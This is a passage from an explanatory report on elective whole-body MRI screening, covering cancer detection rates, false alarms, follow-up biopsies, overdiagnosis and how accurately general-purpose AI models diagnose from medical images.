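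Results from outside the screening companies cover far fewer people. Weill Cornell Medicine, an academic centre in New York where Kierans works, scanned about 160 people in its programme's first 18 months. The Radiological Society of North America's *Whole-Body MRI Expands, Leaving Patients Weighing Risks* reports that 90% of them had a finding and about 30% needed follow-up for something that was not inherently worrying. About 1% of findings were malignant or suspected to be. Weill Cornell also charges for the scan, so it has a financial interest too, but its follow-up rate is six times the one Prenuvo now reports.

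### How many alarms turned out to be cancer?

The answer depends on what counts as an alarm.

| Study | People scanned | What counts as an alarm | Alarms | Confirmed cancers among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hommes and colleagues | 3,603 | MRI finding to be assessed within three months | 381 | 19 (5%) |
| Lee and colleagues | 229 | Lesion suspected of malignancy | 6 | 2 (33%) |
| Hu and colleagues | 2,064 | Scan graded as likely to show cancer | 43 | 21 (49%) |
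| Westgate and colleagues | 1,011 | Scan that led to a diagnostic biopsy | 41 | 21 (51%) |
| Datta and colleagues | 81,786 | Scan graded as suspicious for cancer | 1,776 | Not followed up |

*An initial experience with the use of whole body MRI* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2018) examined routine health checks in South Korea. *Applying ONCO-RADS to whole-body MRI cancer screening* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studied people without symptoms who referred themselves to a hospital programme in Taiwan and paid for the scan. In the Taiwanese study, two radiologists graded the scans on a five-point scale of cancer risk without knowing the outcomes. Cancer was found in 15 of the 35 people with grade 4 and six of the eight with grade 5, which is 49% of the two groups combined. The true share may have been higher, because ten of these 43 people had no further tests to settle the diagnosis.

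*Noncontrast screening whole body MRI with diffusion-weighted imaging for multi cancer detection* (Westgate, Nayeri and colleagues, 2025) reports on Prenuvo patients scanned in 2022, in a study the company calls Polaris. Radiologists' findings led to 41 purely diagnostic biopsies, about half of which found cancer. Counting every route to diagnosis, the scans detected cancer in 22 people, or 2.2%. Although 18% of patients came because of specific symptoms, this does not explain the high yield, since 19 of the 22 people with cancer had not given specific symptoms as their reason for the scan.

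The 51% applies only to patients who had a biopsy. Further scans and consultations had usually ruled out many of the false alarms by then, so the figure overstates the chance that a worrying scan means cancer. Westgate and colleagues do not report how many people had a worrying finding. If a quarter did, roughly the share in Prenuvo's earlier group, fewer than one in ten people with a worrying finding had cancer.

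Much less is known about the people whose scans raised no suspicion. Hu and colleagues did not follow them up systematically, but every participant also had an ultrasound of the neck and abdomen, and 38% had a chest CT scan. These tests found three cancers, two in the lung and one in the thyroid, that the radiologists had not graded as likely cancer on MRI. CFPCLearn concludes that nobody can calculate the sensitivity or specificity of whole-body MRI screening from the existing studies, because they do not show how many people with negative scans had cancer.

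Westgate and colleagues telephoned their patients, typically 14 months after the scan, and learned of two breast cancers that the scan had missed. *Whole-body MRI and cancer screening* (2025), from the Seattle cancer centre Fred Hutch, notes that the breast portion of Prenuvo's scan does not use contrast dye, which the American College of Radiology requires for accredited breast MRI.

In its press release about the study, Prenuvo (2025) advertised a negative predictive value (NPV) of 99.8%, meaning that 99.8% of people with a clear result had no cancer. The company said this gave "high confidence in ruling out cancer when no findings were detected". But in *Clarifying interpretation of cancer detection utility from whole-body MRI* (Chodakiewitz, Durand and Exuzides, 2025), three of Prenuvo's own staff describe the figure as "a proxy metric rather than a formal diagnostic NPV". The figure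 covers everyone who did not have a biopsy, including people with findings, and counts only the cancers that patients knew about and reported.

Even if the 99.8% figure were accurate, it would be less impressive than it sounds, because cancer is rare in this group. The study identified 24 cancers among 1,011 people, including the two that the scan missed. Telling all 1,011 people that they did not have cancer, without scanning anyone, would have been correct for 97.6% of them.

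### Should healthy people have the scan?

In May 2026 two American radiologists, Matthew Davenport and Scott Reeder, published an editorial in *JAMA* against elective whole-body MRI. They called it "unproven" and argued that "the harms likely outweigh the benefits", according to Radiology Business' *Radiologists speak out against whole-body MRI screening in prominent editorial*. Three Prenuvo executives with stock or options in the company replied the next month in a letter, *Evaluating Whole-Body MRI Screening on Its Own Merits* (Patel, Brook and Durand, 2026).

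Prenuvo's staff argue that the scan finds cancer at least as often as accepted screening tests do. Chodakiewitz and colleagues compare its yield of 1.6–2.2% with 0.4–0.5% for mammography and about 0.8–1.1% for lung CT in heavy smokers. They add that 68% of the cancers in the company's study were in organs that have no established screening test, and that 64% had not spread.

These figures show that the scan can find early cancers, but not that finding them helps people. Overdiagnosis also produces a high yield of small, localised cancers, as the thyroid cancers in South Korea and the lung cancers in Taiwan suggest. The comparison with mammography is also uneven, because the whole-body figure counts cancers in many organs, while the mammography figure counts only breast cancers.

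Page's *Doctors urge caution regarding elective MRI scans* describes a trial of ovarian screening that Davenport and Reeder cite. Doctors diagnosed ovarian cancer in 212 women in the screening group, but screening did not reduce deaths, and more than 1,000 patients had unnecessary surgery. Patel and colleagues object that it is unfair to judge a modern multi-organ scan by old single-organ programmes. Their objection is reasonable for organs where early treatment might work better, but whole-body MRI also covers the ovaries and thyroid, and scanning other organs at the same time does not make early detection in those two more useful.

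Patel and colleagues have a stronger argument about diseases other than cancer. The scan also finds fatty liver, aneurysms (bulges in arteries) and fibroids (benign growths in the womb), some of which are common in middle age. Critics often leave these findings out when they reason that most alarms must be false because cancer is rare in healthy people. A correct report of fatty liver is not a false positive, so the share of alarms confirmed as cancer understates how often the radiologist was right. A correct finding benefits the customer only if it leads to better treatment or healthier habits. Prescan's customers did report some healthier habits, including less smoking and more exercise, but the study had no unscreened group for comparison.

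The letter also describes evidence of harm as limited, which is fair for lasting distress. Zugni and colleagues describe a survey of 2,188 people from the German study about two and a half years after their scans. Their depressive symptoms and quality of life did not differ significantly from those of 2,232 people who had not had the scan. In the short term, however, 29% of the 471 participants who learned of a potentially relevant finding reported moderate to severe distress. This is much higher than the 5–6% of Prescan customers who felt insecure or more worried, partly because those figures include customers with nothing to worry about.

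Whole-body MRI is physically safe for most people. It uses no ionising radiation, unlike CT, and most programmes do not inject contrast dye. The physical risks come mainly from follow-up procedures, such as a biopsy that causes bleeding.

A randomized trial could settle whether the scan lengthens lives, but nobody has run one. Otis Brawley, a cancer specialist at Johns Hopkins University, told MedCity News that it would need 50,000 to 150,000 participants and take 10 to 30 years. Davenport argues that companies also have little reason to run it, because a trial that found no benefit would end the product, while a successful one would force insurers to cover the scan and make its price collapse.

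Daniel Durand, Prenuvo's chief medical officer, told MedCity News that critics mistake a lack of proof that the scan works for proof that it doesn't. He asked whether women would have mammography today if it had faced such opposition in the 1980s or 1990s. He is right that nobody has shown the scan to be useless, but his analogy is weaker because, by the 1980s, a randomized trial that began in New York in 1963 had found that screening reduced deaths from breast cancer.

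Other companies say critics treat very different services as if they were the same. Function Health, which owns the screening company Ezra, says it concentrates on the highest-risk cancers in selected organs instead of flagging everything. SimonMed says it gets fewer false positives by using AI and specialist radiologists. Both approaches could plausibly help, but neither company gave MedCity News figures showing how much.

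Both sides agree that people may choose the scan for themselves, and Davenport and Reeder say so explicitly. Some customers may value reassurance enough to pay for it, whether or not the scan helps them live longer. The two sides disagree about whether customers understand what they are buying, and a customer who reads that the scan can rule out cancer with 99.8% confidence does not understand it.

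The American College of Radiology (2023) does not believe there is enough evidence to recommend total-body screening for people with no symptoms, risk factors or family history that suggests disease. It warns that the scans will produce many non-specific findings that lead to unnecessary tests and expense without improving health. RSNA still cited this as the college's position in July 2026. CFPCLearn also advises against encouraging the scan.

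Hospitals differ on whether to offer whole-body scans. Weill Cornell does, partly because its radiologists expect people to have the scan anyway and think they can do it better than a private company. Fred Hutch and its partner, UW Medicine, do not offer it to the general public, and their radiologists will not officially reinterpret whole-body scans from elsewhere. A customer with a worrying result may therefore have trouble getting a second opinion from a radiologist, while a chatbot will usually give one immediately.

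## What happens after an unexpected finding?

Most people who learn of an unexpected finding see a doctor and have another scan, but far fewer have a biopsy or an operation. The best evidence comes from British and German research projects that scanned volunteers and then tracked their care. In both projects, radiologists read the scans and the volunteers received official notice of anything worrying, so people may respond differently to a chatbot's reading.

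### The first six months

*Impact of detecting potentially serious incidental findings during multi-modal imaging* (Gibson, Littlejohns and colleagues, 2018) followed the 179 UK Biobank volunteers mentioned earlier, in whom radiologists saw a potentially serious finding after reading their scans in full. A finding counted as potentially serious if the suspected condition could shorten the person's life or badly affect major body functions or quality of life. Each volunteer got a letter advising them to see their GP (family doctor). The researchers then surveyed the volunteers and their GPs for up to six months.

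| What happened next | Final diagnosis serious | Final diagnosis not serious | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacted their GP | 20 of 20 | 146 of 146 | 100% |
| Further scan | 17 of 20 | 117 of 150 | 79% |
| Referral to a specialist | 17 of 20 | 92 of 150 | 64% |
| Blood tests | 6 of 20 | 44 of 150 | 29% |
| Invasive procedure or operation | 11 of 18 | 12 of 144 | 14% |
| Change of medication | 8 of 18 | 9 of 144 | 10% |

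Of the 1,000 people scanned, 23 had an invasive procedure. Eleven of them had serious disease. The other 12, about 1% of everyone scanned, had a procedure for something that did not prove serious. People with serious disease were much more likely to have a procedure, but there were few of them. Most false alarms ended without an invasive procedure, often after another scan.

The 21 serious diagnoses included six aneurysms of the aorta, the body's main artery, and three lung tumours. About one in five people with a worrying heart or brain scan had a serious condition, compared with three of the 68 whose alarm came from the body scan, which ran from the neck to the knees. Two doctors judged which diagnoses were serious. They counted diseases the patient already knew about as not serious, so some alarms that didn't lead to a serious diagnosis were still correct.

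Korbmacher-Böttcher and colleagues cite a more encouraging result from UK Biobank, where about a fifth of potentially serious findings led to a serious diagnosis. The figure comes from *Factors associated with potentially serious incidental findings and with serious final diagnoses* (Gibson, Nolan and colleagues, 2019), a study of 7,334 volunteers. Of these, 283 had a potentially serious finding, and 54 of those 283 had a serious diagnosis. But this figure combines the two ways of reading scans compared earlier. Among people with a finding, 12% had a serious diagnosis when radiologists read every scan in full, and 32% did when radiographers chose which scans to pass on. Someone who asks an AI model to look for anything wrong wants something close to a full reading, so 12% is probably the better guide.

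Serious diagnoses were more common in older volunteers. Smoking, weight, alcohol and existing illness did not significantly predict them, though with only 54 cases the researchers could have missed a real link. Still, the results offer no easy way to identify whose alarms deserve the most attention.

### How many people have a biopsy?

Richter, Sierocinski and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of incidental findings from whole-body MRI*, measured how often findings led to biopsies. They used the Study of Health in Pomerania, which examined adults from the general population of north-eastern Germany. Of the 6,753 people in the analysis, 3,371 had a whole-body MRI. Of those scanned, 1,022 (30%) were told about a finding, usually in a letter advising them to see a doctor. For 851 of these 1,022 people, the finding was a suspected tumour.

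The researchers searched the records of the region's main pathology department for biopsies in the two years before and the two years after each person's examination. The number of biopsies rose by 42%, from 938 to 1,333. Part of this rise would have happened anyway, because the volunteers were getting older. People who have just learned that they have cancer may also be less likely to join a study, which would make the number of biopsies in the earlier period unusually low.

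Richter and colleagues compared people who learned of an MRI finding with everyone else, including those who had no scan. After adjusting for age, sex, hospital stays, cancer history and other differences, they found that learning of an MRI finding roughly doubled the biopsy rate (2.17 times, 95% confidence interval 1.76 to 2.68). An abnormal blood or urine result raised it by only 37%. Participants got their blood and urine results on paper without any advice to see a doctor, which may explain some of the difference.

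| Biopsy result | No MRI finding reported (5,731 people), before | After | MRI finding reported (1,022 people), before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tumour | 443 | 523 | 97 | 169 |
| Benign tumour | 57 | 52 | 28 | 37 |
| Precancerous change | 49 | 61 | 12 | 20 |
| Cancer | 57 | 90 | 18 | 40 |

The table leaves out repeat biopsies of known disease and reports without a clear diagnosis. Of the 266 biopsies in the last column, 64% showed no tumour, 14% showed a benign one and 15% showed cancer.

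By a rough estimate from these counts, the MRI findings led to about 55 extra biopsies showing no tumour and 12 extra showing cancer among the 1,022 people. That is four or five negative biopsies for each one that found cancer. The estimate assumes that, without the findings, each type of result would have risen only as fast as it did among everyone else. The numbers are small, and Richter and colleagues did not check whether each biopsy was of the organ with the finding. They also missed many biopsies that other laboratories analysed, especially for people who lived far from the hospital, but the main result held among people living nearby.

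Richter and colleagues conclude that the benefit of telling people about unexpected findings is "limited at best" and that research projects should report fewer of them. Their biopsy records are not enough to establish this, because they do not show whether earlier treatment helped the people with cancer. The records do show that many people had unnecessary needle or surgical biopsies, and they do not include the scans and appointments that came before.

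American insurance records show a similar pattern in breast screening. *Downstream Mammary and Extramammary Cascade Services and Spending* (Ganguli, Keating and colleagues, 2022) compared 9,208 women who had a breast MRI, apparently for screening, with 9,208 similar women who had a mammogram. In the next six months, the MRI group had 17 more breast procedures per 100 women but only three more new breast diagnoses per 100, which were not necessarily cancer. Breast-related follow-up care cost $564 more per woman.

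A breast MRI also shows neighbouring organs such as the liver. The MRI group had about 16 more medical visits per 100 women for possible problems outside the breast, but no significant increase in scans or procedures for those problems. Many of these visits may therefore have ended without a further scan or procedure.

Women who choose an MRI might use more healthcare in general. To test this, the researchers counted knee X-rays, which a breast scan should not affect, and found almost identical rates in the two groups (4.2 and 4.3 per 100 women). This is a sensible check, but it can't rule out that the MRI group was more worried about breast cancer in particular.

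### Why the organ matters

The right response to a finding depends partly on how likely it is to be cancer. O'Sullivan and colleagues pooled studies of what incidental findings turned out to be.

| Organ | Share of incidental findings that were malignant |
|---|---|
| Breast | 42% |
| Ovary | 28% |
| Thyroid | 28% |
| Kidney | About 25% |
| Colon | 17% |
| Prostate | 11% |
| Parotid (a salivary gland) | 5% |
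| Adrenal gland | Close to 0% |
| Brain | Close to 0% |

Some of these figures are very uncertain. The plausible range is 11% to 48% for the ovary and 1% to 28% for the prostate. The colon, prostate and parotid figures include patients who had cancer elsewhere, in whom a new lump is more likely to be malignant. Only the adrenal estimate met the reviewers' standards for both the amount and the consistency of the evidence.

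The main concern with an adrenal lump is usually hormones, since about 12% of patients have a mild excess of cortisol. Doctors can check for this with laboratory tests, and a single CT scan without dye is often enough to rule out cancer. European guidelines from 2016 suggest no further imaging if the lump is uniform, smaller than 4 cm and measures 10 or less on the CT scale, where water is 0. A reading that low means the lump contains a lot of fat and is benign. An American guideline from 2009 recommended another scan after three to six months, then yearly scans for one or two years. O'Sullivan and colleagues consider these repeat scans hard to justify when fewer than 1% of adrenal lumps are malignant.

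A brain finding can be dangerous without being cancer. About 4% of incidental brain findings were aneurysms, which can burst. A benign tumour can also do serious harm by pressing on nearby tissue, as in one UK Biobank volunteer whose tumour was squeezing the brainstem. But most brain findings are not urgent. In one review of 2,082 patients, 55% needed no referral, 39% needed a routine one and 6% needed an urgent or fairly urgent one. A brain biopsy is risky, so doctors often prefer to repeat the scan and see whether anything has changed.

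When a scan shows something unexpected in a kidney, doctors usually first check whether it is a simple fluid-filled cyst, which is harmless, or a solid mass. They can often tell from an ultrasound or a scan with contrast dye. For a solid mass, they may recommend surgery, a biopsy or regular scans, depending on its size and the patient's health.

The malignancy rate for thyroid findings is close to the rate for kidney findings, but it is a poor guide to what doctors should do. Because overdiagnosis is common, doctors use ultrasound to decide which nodules need a needle biopsy, and deliberately leave many small ones alone. O'Sullivan and colleagues warn that some of the thyroid and breast cancers in their figures may be overdiagnosed, so a high malignancy rate does not mean that patients benefit from a biopsy.

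### Thyroid cancer in South Korea

In 1999, South Korea launched a national cancer screening programme that did not include the thyroid, but ultrasound was cheap and many people had their necks scanned anyway. Medical Xpress' *Screening to blame for thyroid cancer 'epidemic' in South Korea* (2016) reports that the rate of thyroid cancer rose from 6.3 per 100,000 people in 1999 to 47.5 in 2009. It describes a study in *The BMJ*, a medical journal, that attributed the rise to small tumours, most of which screening had probably detected.

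*Role of breast cancer screening in the overdiagnosis of thyroid cancer* reports that the death rate from thyroid cancer had stayed at about 0.5 per 100,000 people a year for ten years. As in Taiwan, better treatment or earlier diagnosis could in theory have hidden a real rise in dangerous cancer. Gilbert Welch, an American doctor who studied the Korean figures, finds this implausible. In The ASCO Post's *South Korean study sparks warnings about the hazards of overscreening*, he argued that if screening were saving lives, the death rate would fall or rise more slowly, "not stay perfectly flat".

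In *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) used national insurance records to identify 434,228 people diagnosed with thyroid cancer between 2005 and 2018. Surgeons removed at least part of the thyroid in 90% of them and the whole gland in 66%. About 44% had radioactive iodine, which destroys any remaining thyroid tissue. Patients who lose the whole gland must take hormone tablets for life, and the operation sometimes damages the nerves that control the voice or the glands that regulate calcium.

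*Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer* reports that the incidence of thyroid cancer in Korea peaked in 2012 at 12 times its 1999 level and had fallen to seven times that level by 2015. In 2014, some Korean doctors publicly criticised thyroid screening, the media covered the criticism, and the number of thyroid operations fell steeply.

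Public criticism cannot explain the whole decline, because the decline began before it. *Decreasing trends in thyroid cancer incidence in South Korea* dates the start to 2012–2013, when few Korean doctors were worried about overdiagnosis. One possible earlier cause is a 2010 Korean Thyroid Association guideline that limited needle biopsies. The rate began falling at almost the same time in nearly every age group. A change in testing would produce that pattern, and it is hard to think of a biological cause that would. Anaplastic thyroid cancer, a rare type that usually kills quickly, showed no comparable rise and fall.

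Kim and colleagues raise the possibility that doctors have since become too relaxed. Among patients diagnosed in 2013, there were 0.76 thyroid cancer deaths per 1,000 patients per year, compared with 2.70 among those diagnosed in 2018. But this rate can rise even if the number of deaths doesn't. Suppose doctors in a country diagnose 10,000 cases of thyroid cancer, most of them harmless, and ten people die of it. If doctors then diagnose only 5,000 cases and ten people still die, the death rate among patients doubles.

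The 2018 figure also looks worse because follow-up ended in 2019, less than two years later for those patients, and the most aggressive cancers kill early. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that deaths in the overall population kept declining into the late 2010s. If doctors were missing many dangerous cancers, deaths should eventually rise, although those from slow-growing cancers could take longer to appear.

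*Epidemiological Trends, Inter-Cancer Correlations, and Incidence Projections for 61 Cancer Types* reports 35,440 cases of thyroid cancer in South Korea in 2023, up from 3,407 in 1999. An older population explains some of the increase, but a tenfold rise suggests that considerable overdiagnosis continues.

### Why do doctors keep testing?

Some patients with small thyroid tumours could choose regular scans instead of surgery, but The ASCO Post reports that few did. Welch said he understood why, because once a doctor has told someone they have cancer, "the horse is out of the barn". Doctors also find it hard to ignore a finding, even when they doubt it matters.

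*Curbing Cascades of Care* (Ganguli, 2022) gives the example of Rodrigo, a healthy 30-year-old who goes for a routine check-up. His doctor hears a faint, probably harmless heart murmur and orders an ultrasound of the heart. The ultrasound suggests high pressure in the arteries of the lungs. A cardiologist then sends Rodrigo to hospital, where doctors thread a catheter into his heart and find that the pressure is normal. Each decision was reasonable given the result before it. The best chance to avoid the catheter came at the start, when Rodrigo's doctor could have explained that the murmur was almost certainly harmless and waited to see whether he developed symptoms.

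In a 2019 survey of American internists by Ganguli and colleagues, 77% had seen an incidental finding lead to an invasive test in the previous year, and 51% had seen one lead to a hospital stay. Far more doctors said these cascades of follow-up care had caused their patients psychological harm (68%) or financial burden (58%) than physical harm (16%). The cascades affected doctors too, with 69% reporting wasted time and effort and 45% reporting anxiety.

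Doctors often reported harm even when a cascade uncovered something important. Describing their most recent case, they reported harm to the patient or themselves in 82% of cascades that uncovered something important and 87% of those that did not.

The survey also asked doctors why they had investigated their most recent incidental finding. They could give several reasons.

| Reason for investigating further | Share of doctors |
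|---|---|
| The finding seemed clinically important | 59% |
| Normal practice among colleagues or in the community | 44% |
| Fear of a lawsuit | 31% |
| The patient asked for it | 20% |
| Another doctor advised it | 20% |

Most doctors thought the finding might matter, but about four in ten did not give clinical importance as a reason. Nearly half were worried about an undiagnosed chronic disease, and 44% about a new cancer. MDLinx's *99% of doctors have faced this diagnostic dilemma* describes a related study in which the same doctors read fictional cases. In that study, 62% said they would order more tests when they had no evidence to guide them.

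In the survey, 53% of the doctors knew of no guideline covering their most recent case. Their fear of lawsuits also had some basis. Almost a fifth had faced a malpractice suit, and 11% of those sued had faced one for failing to follow up an incidental finding. A doctor is probably more likely to be sued for missing a cancer than for ordering an unnecessary scan.

Seeing cascades of follow-up tests does not reliably make doctors more cautious about ordering the original test, even though fruitless cascades are more common. About a third of doctors said that a cascade that led to an important discovery had made them more likely to order the original test again. A similar share of those who had seen a fruitless cascade said it had made them less likely to do so.

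The survey did not cover AI readings. A patient who arrives with a chatbot's report of a possible tumour could plausibly make it even harder for the doctor to stop follow-up testing, because the patient wants an answer and the doctor must justify doing nothing.

### How much worry does a finding cause?

In UK Biobank, 17% of people with a potentially serious finding said it had affected their emotional wellbeing or that of their family and friends. The true share was probably higher, because another 62 volunteers or their GPs mentioned worry in their written comments. In interviews, volunteers tended to say they had assumed the worst when the letter came. Some had expected cancer or an aneurysm and were surprised that the finding could turn out to be harmless.

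True alarms upset people more often than false ones. Seven of the 15 people with a serious diagnosis who answered the question reported an emotional effect, compared with 14 of the 109 whose diagnosis was not serious. Six of the 15 said their health was worse than before the scan, and none said it was better. One volunteer who faced a dangerous operation felt "mugged by medical technology".

Of 145 people, 142 said they were glad to know about the finding. Their GPs thought that only 59% of patients had benefited overall and that 41% had ended up worse off. Even among patients whose finding was not serious, the GPs thought slightly more than half had benefited. These are opinions, and neither patients nor GPs could know what would have happened without the scan. Only 37% of the volunteers thought researchers should always tell people about such findings, and many changed their minds between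 six weeks and six months.

Most of the distress seems to fade. The German volunteers whom Korbmacher-Böttcher and colleagues followed showed no significant increase in depression after six months and no lasting effect over four years. The larger Pomeranian study also found no lasting difference after two to three years, despite considerable distress at first.

The four-year results are limited by missing data as well as by the small number of people with a finding. The project scanned 400 people, but the analysis includes only 212, mostly because the others had missing data from the last examination. If people who had a bad experience were less likely to return, the results would look too reassuring.

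The scan itself didn't clearly improve the volunteers' mood either. They had slightly better mental health scores than 643 people who had no scan, but they had already been less depressed six years before the MRI. The differences were also less than one point on scales that run to 24 or 27, too small to matter clinically. General questionnaires like these can miss narrower worries, such as when someone feels well for most of the year but dreads each follow-up scan.

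## How accurately do general-purpose AI models diagnose from scans?

In about a year, the best general-purpose models improved from well below the accuracy of trainee radiologists on difficult cases to nearly that of specialists. They still score well below radiologists on a test that penalises confident mistakes. Most of these tests consist of images that show disease, so they measure how well a model names an illness but not how often it would raise a false alarm for a healthy person.

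### How the tests work

To test a model, researchers need cases with known answers, a prompt, a scoring rule and usually some doctors who read the same images. Each choice affects the result. Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE), from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India, is a useful example because the lab tested the ordinary web versions of chatbots that patients use. Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, describe the first version. (This is a separate group from the Prenuvo researchers, whose lead author is also called Datta.)

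Radiologists and trainees from several institutions contributed cases, and two experienced radiologists chose 50 of them. They wanted difficult diagnoses that both had seen in the previous five years and that a reader could make from one image, and they left out cases with several plausible answers. The lab keeps the images private so that developers cannot train models on them.

In August 2025, the researchers gave each image to five models with their reasoning modes switched on. They asked each model to act as a radiologist and give the most specific diagnosis in one line, without explaining it or expressing doubt. Experts who did not know whose answers they were marking gave one point for an exact match, half a point for a partly correct diagnosis and nothing for a wrong one. The researchers ran each model three times and averaged the scores. Four radiologists and four trainees read the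 same images.

The doctors saw only one image per case and no history, so their scores do not measure how often radiologists are right in practice. A single image without a history is closer to what a consumer might upload, but an expert had picked each image to show the disease, and a layperson usually can't make that selection.

### From 30% to 51% in three months

| Reader | All 50 cases | CT | MRI | X-ray |
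|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 83% | 79% | 98% | 89% |
| Trainees | 45% | 57% | 58% | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 30% | 22% | 45% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 29% | 35% | 22% |
| OpenAI o3 | 23% | 19% | 33% | 22% |
| Grok-4 | 12% | 8% | 23% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1% | 1% | 0% | 3% |

The trainees' overall score of 45% does not match their scores on the three types of scan, which average about 56%. The models' figures are consistent, so the gap between models and trainees may have been wider than the overall scores indicate.

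A model can miss a disease and raise a false alarm on the same image. GPT-5 did both on a scan of a patient with a ureterocele, a swelling where the tube from the kidney enters the bladder. It missed the ureterocele, reported many cysts in two normal kidneys and diagnosed polycystic kidney disease, an inherited condition that can lead to kidney failure. A patient who believed this diagnosis might ask for genetic tests while the ureterocele went untreated.

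Reasoning for longer about the cysts will not help a model find the swelling if it has not seen it. Raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from low to high through its developer interface increased the average response time from about 10 to 66 seconds but accuracy only from 25% to 26%.

Newer models still have trouble with non-medical images. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on simple tasks, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96–98% of the tasks right on a single attempt. Of all wrong answers, 73% involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than with text.

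In November 2025, the CRASH Lab gave the same 50 cases to Google's new Gemini 3 Pro. It scored 51% through a web interface and averaged 57% over three runs through the developer interface (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*). In one case, GPT-5 had mistaken appendicitis for a bowel that had folded into itself. Gemini 3 Pro found the swollen appendix, ruled out several similar conditions and correctly diagnosed appendicitis.

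The claim in the title depends on the trainees' disputed score. If they scored 45%, Gemini 3 Pro beat them through its web interface by the equivalent of three cases out of 50. If they scored 56%, it did slightly worse than they did through the web interface and about the same through the developer interface. Either way, the best score through a web interface rose by 21 percentage points in about three months.

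The answers also varied between attempts. Gemini 3 Pro scored 29.5, 26 and 30 points in three runs through the developer interface. In the earlier test, GPT-5's repeated answers agreed fairly well, while Claude Opus 4.1's agreed no more than expected by chance. Someone who uploads the same scan twice may therefore get different diagnoses.

### When "I don't know" is the better answer

In the first version of RadLE, wrong diagnoses and blank answers both scored zero, so guessing carried no penalty. The second version, from July 2026, penalises confident mistakes. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that the lab tested 16 models and a panel of radiologists on 200 cases. The models rated their confidence from 0 to 4 and could answer "I don't know".

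A correct answer with high confidence earns full points, a wrong answer with high confidence loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. The maximum is 2,000 points, or ten per case if every case counts equally. If the ureterocele were one of these cases, a model that confidently diagnosed polycystic kidneys would lose ten points and need a confident correct answer on another case to get back to zero.

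If a model has probability *p* of being right, a fully confident answer earns on average

10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10 points.

A guess gains points on average only if its chance of being right is above 50%. At 40%, the model would lose two points on average, so "I don't know" is better. Under the first version's rule, the same guess would score an average of 0.4 points out of one, and guessing would always be the better choice.

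The rule may measure calibration only crudely. If lower confidence reduces the gain and the loss by the same amount, a model would score best by reporting full confidence whenever it was more likely to be right than wrong. Distinguishing a 60% chance of being right from a 95% chance would not raise its score, although the difference matters a great deal to a patient.

The radiologists scored 988.7 points, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Someone who answered every case with full confidence would score about 989 by getting 75% of cases right and 758 by getting 69% right. Real readers vary their confidence, so these percentages are not their actual accuracy.

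Gemini 3 Pro had the highest raw accuracy of any model, nearly matching the radiologists. But its confidence-weighted score was no higher than Claude Fable 5's, which put it at least 230 points below the radiologists' score. It must have been more confident than the radiologists when wrong, less confident when right, or both. The lab found that several models would have scored much better if they had declined to answer more often.

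The lab also measured how well models hand over cases to a specialist. The score combines how reliable a model's own answers are, what share of cases it handles alone, and whether it passes on the uncertain ones. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 scored highest. Its rate of false answers had recently fallen by nearly half because it declined to answer more often. Models with publicly available weights and models trained specifically for medicine scored poorly because they attempted nearly every case and often gave wrong answers with medium or high confidence.

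When an AI model in a hospital hands over a scan it can't diagnose, a radiologist can take the case. At home, a person who gets "I don't know" from a chatbot still has to find a doctor, and may have turned to AI because they could not afford one. They would still be better off than if the chatbot had confidently given a false alarm, which would also leave them needing a doctor.

These results predate Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. Scores rose quickly in 2025, so the newest models probably do better than these results suggest.

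### A newer model that invented more

Greater accuracy does not guarantee fewer fabricated findings. Dana Brin and colleagues at Sheba Medical Center in Israel tested GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could interpret images, on 230 examinations. They later gave GPT-5 the same examinations and prompts and published the results in January 2026, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Doubts cast on clinical readiness of ChatGPT-5*.

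| Share of the examinations | GPT-4V | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of scan correct | 100% | 100% |
| Part of the body correct | 87.1% | 97.8% |
| Disease or abnormality correct | 35.2% | 40.0% |
| At least one fabricated finding | 46.8% | 60.0% |
| Omission | 16.2% | 22.2% |

GPT-5 was much better at recognising the body part, slightly better at identifying what was wrong and worse on both kinds of error. The share of correct diagnoses rose from 9.1% to 33.8% on ultrasound but fell from 36.4% to 30.1% on CT, where the share of examinations with a fabricated finding rose from 51.5% to 73.8%. Fabricated findings were least common on X-rays, appearing in 26.4% of examinations with GPT-5.

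One possible explanation is that GPT-5 wrote longer descriptions of the images, which gave it more chances to make errors. This would make the comparison between the models less fair, but the patient would still receive the false findings.

A model can recognise the type of scan perfectly and still get the diagnosis wrong. *NeuroVLM-Bench* (2026) similarly found that most models identified the type of brain scan almost perfectly, but even the best had the most difficulty naming the specific subtype of disease. A layperson may therefore trust an answer too much because it begins by correctly describing a CT scan of the head.

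### Models trained on hospital scans

General-purpose models learn mostly from public data, which includes few CT and MRI scans. Hospitals cannot freely publish head scans, for example, because the patient's facial features could identify them. Researchers at the University of Michigan avoided this problem by training a model, NeuroVFM, inside their own health system. AZoLifeSciences' *Hospital-Trained AI Outperforms GPT-5 At Reading Brain Scans* reports that they used 566,915 CT and MRI examinations from two decades of ordinary care. The model learned to predict the main features of hidden parts of a scan from the rest, so radiologists did not have to label anything.

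The researchers connected NeuroVFM to a language model to write up its findings, then compared its reports with those of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 300 examinations. Clinicians preferred NeuroVFM's reports more than twice as often as GPT-5's. NeuroVFM's reports also contained fewer factual errors and far fewer fabricated findings.

In a week-long trial with more than 1,100 new scans, the NeuroVFM system correctly sorted 92.6% into urgent and non-urgent cases, compared with 71.2% for a system that used GPT-5. NeuroVFM was still far from safe to use alone, because it missed critical findings in 21 of the 155 patients who had them, or about 14%.

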